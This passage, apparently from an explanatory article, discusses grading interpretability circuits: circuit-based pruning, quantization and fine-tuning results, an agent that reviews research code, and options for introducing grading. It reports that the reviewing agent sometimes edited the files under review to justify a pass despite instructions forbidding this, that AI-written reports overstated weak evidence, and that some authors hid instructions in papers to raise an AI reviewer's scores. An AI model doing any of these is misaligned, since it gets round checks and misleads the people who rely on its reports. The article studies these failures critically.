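| EAP | Circuit | 87% | 65% |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57% | 43% |
| Random choice | Control | 52% | 39% |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50% | 38% |
| Weight size | Standard | 50% | 38% |
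| Wanda, which combines weights and activations | Standard | 50% | 38% |

Circuits sometimes helped a lot, but the best result came from a standard method that uses no circuit. EAP-IG, the library's recommended default, produced a model that did worse than a coin flip. Across ten ways of choosing a circuit, including one not in the table, the methods whose circuits scored better under patching tended to produce worse models (rank correlation −0.78), so a high faithfulness score would have been a poor guide to which circuit to use.

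That correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes on other tasks. It shows that a faithfulness grade can't replace a test of the intended use, but not that faithful circuits are generally less useful.

The relationship was different when they used circuits to choose which parts of the model to keep at higher numerical precision and stored the rest at lower precision. Faithfulness under ablation predicted how much accuracy the model kept, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods, but faithfulness under patching did not. Which form of ablation matters may therefore depend on how the circuit will be used.

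In a third experiment, they trained only the 30% of the model that a circuit marked as important. With IBCircuit, accuracy reached 69.7%, compared with 67.7% after training the whole model. Training a random 30% reached 66.7%, so the circuit's lead over a random choice was three points, or only nine of the 300 test questions. Across 16 combinations of model and method, the average difference between the circuit and the random choice was −0.1 points.

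Training only the circuit did less damage to the model's general language ability than training the whole model, but so did training random parts. The benefit came from leaving 70% of the model unchanged. Without the random control, the researchers could have credited the circuit with this benefit.

The pragmatic view therefore needs controls as much as the mechanistic one does. Its outcomes are easier to observe, since anyone can count correct answers after an edit. But for some safety claims, such as that a circuit shows why a model will not deceive its users in a new situation, there may be no safe way to observe the outcome first. Those claims have to depend more on evidence about the mechanism, so a careful grade would be most useful for them.

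### Reviews by agents that run the code

Automated review could make checking easier. Bai and colleagues give their agent the research plan, the report, the code and data, and a guide to running them. One part of the system checks whether the plan, code and conclusions match. Another repeats the experiment without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the expected answer, and a separate agent compares the two sets of results. A final part tests whether the finding holds for new models or data.

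Of the 30 test projects, ten were attempts by AI agents to reproduce known findings, ten were explorations of open questions by AI agents, and ten were by human researchers. The human reviewers listed 87 failures, and the agent found 67 of them. Some of these would have been hard to find from the paper alone. For example, in a study of how a model predicts acronyms, the agent got a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention.

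It also caught claims that contradicted the reports' own results. One AI-written report on the IOI task said that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

The human reviewers found 20 failures that the agent missed. In one, a report cited a figure of +0.13 to support a neuron's role across a whole task, but the figure came from a single translation exercise.

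It is less clear how many of the 51 extra problems were real. The agent reviewed each project three times, and the researchers counted a check as failed if any run failed it, which catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. The human reviewers gave the agent's work more than 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one run per project and were authors of the study. Some disagreements came from the checklist's wording. For example, the agent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when the human reviewers did not.

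More seriously, the agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing. In early runs it did this to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade editing. Stricter instructions nearly stopped this, but an auditor would still need to lock the files. Authors may also try to influence an AI reviewer, and Bai and colleagues note that some authors hid instructions in their papers to raise their scores. *MechEvalAgent* lists how to evaluate the evaluators as an unsolved problem.

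Even so, the agent would save a lot of expert time. It took about an hour on a human-written project, while people often needed more than 3.35 hours. For 100 papers, that would replace over 335 hours of expert time with about 100 hours of computing, plus the time to check what the agent found. A conference could use it to find code that doesn't run and numbers that don't match, but people would still have to decide whether a paper used the right control.

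### Three ways to introduce grading

| Option | Who checks | Problems it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The authors, then any reader | Missing controls and unclear claims | Authors with weak evidence can leave it out |
| Conference requirement | Reviewers, with help from software | Missing information, broken code and results that don't match | Authors may do the minimum needed to pass |
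| Outside certification | An independent body with access to the model | Errors that need private data or repeated experiments | No suitable body or agreed standard exists |

A voluntary report is worth adopting now because it requires no agreement on thresholds and doesn't oblige authors to run checks they lack the resources for. However, the authors who most need to complete it have the least reason to. Readers can reduce this problem by treating any check missing from the report as one that wasn't run.

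A conference could go further by requiring the report for any paper that claims to have confirmed a mechanism, along with code that reproduces the main result. It should not require a minimum grade. Graders have not shown that they agree with one another, and a minimum would encourage authors to choose whichever ablation or circuit size meets it. Reviewers could reject a paper for hiding a failed test, but not just because a test failed. A trial with a random half of submissions would show how much time the report takes and whether it changes what reviewers notice.

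Outside certification makes sense only for claims that support a particular high-stakes decision, such as releasing a model because a circuit supposedly controls a dangerous behaviour. Before anyone relies on certification, two independent teams should audit the same set of claims, some containing deliberate errors, without seeing each other's results. If the teams miss the errors or disagree, a regulator would have little reason to trust a circuit because they approved it.
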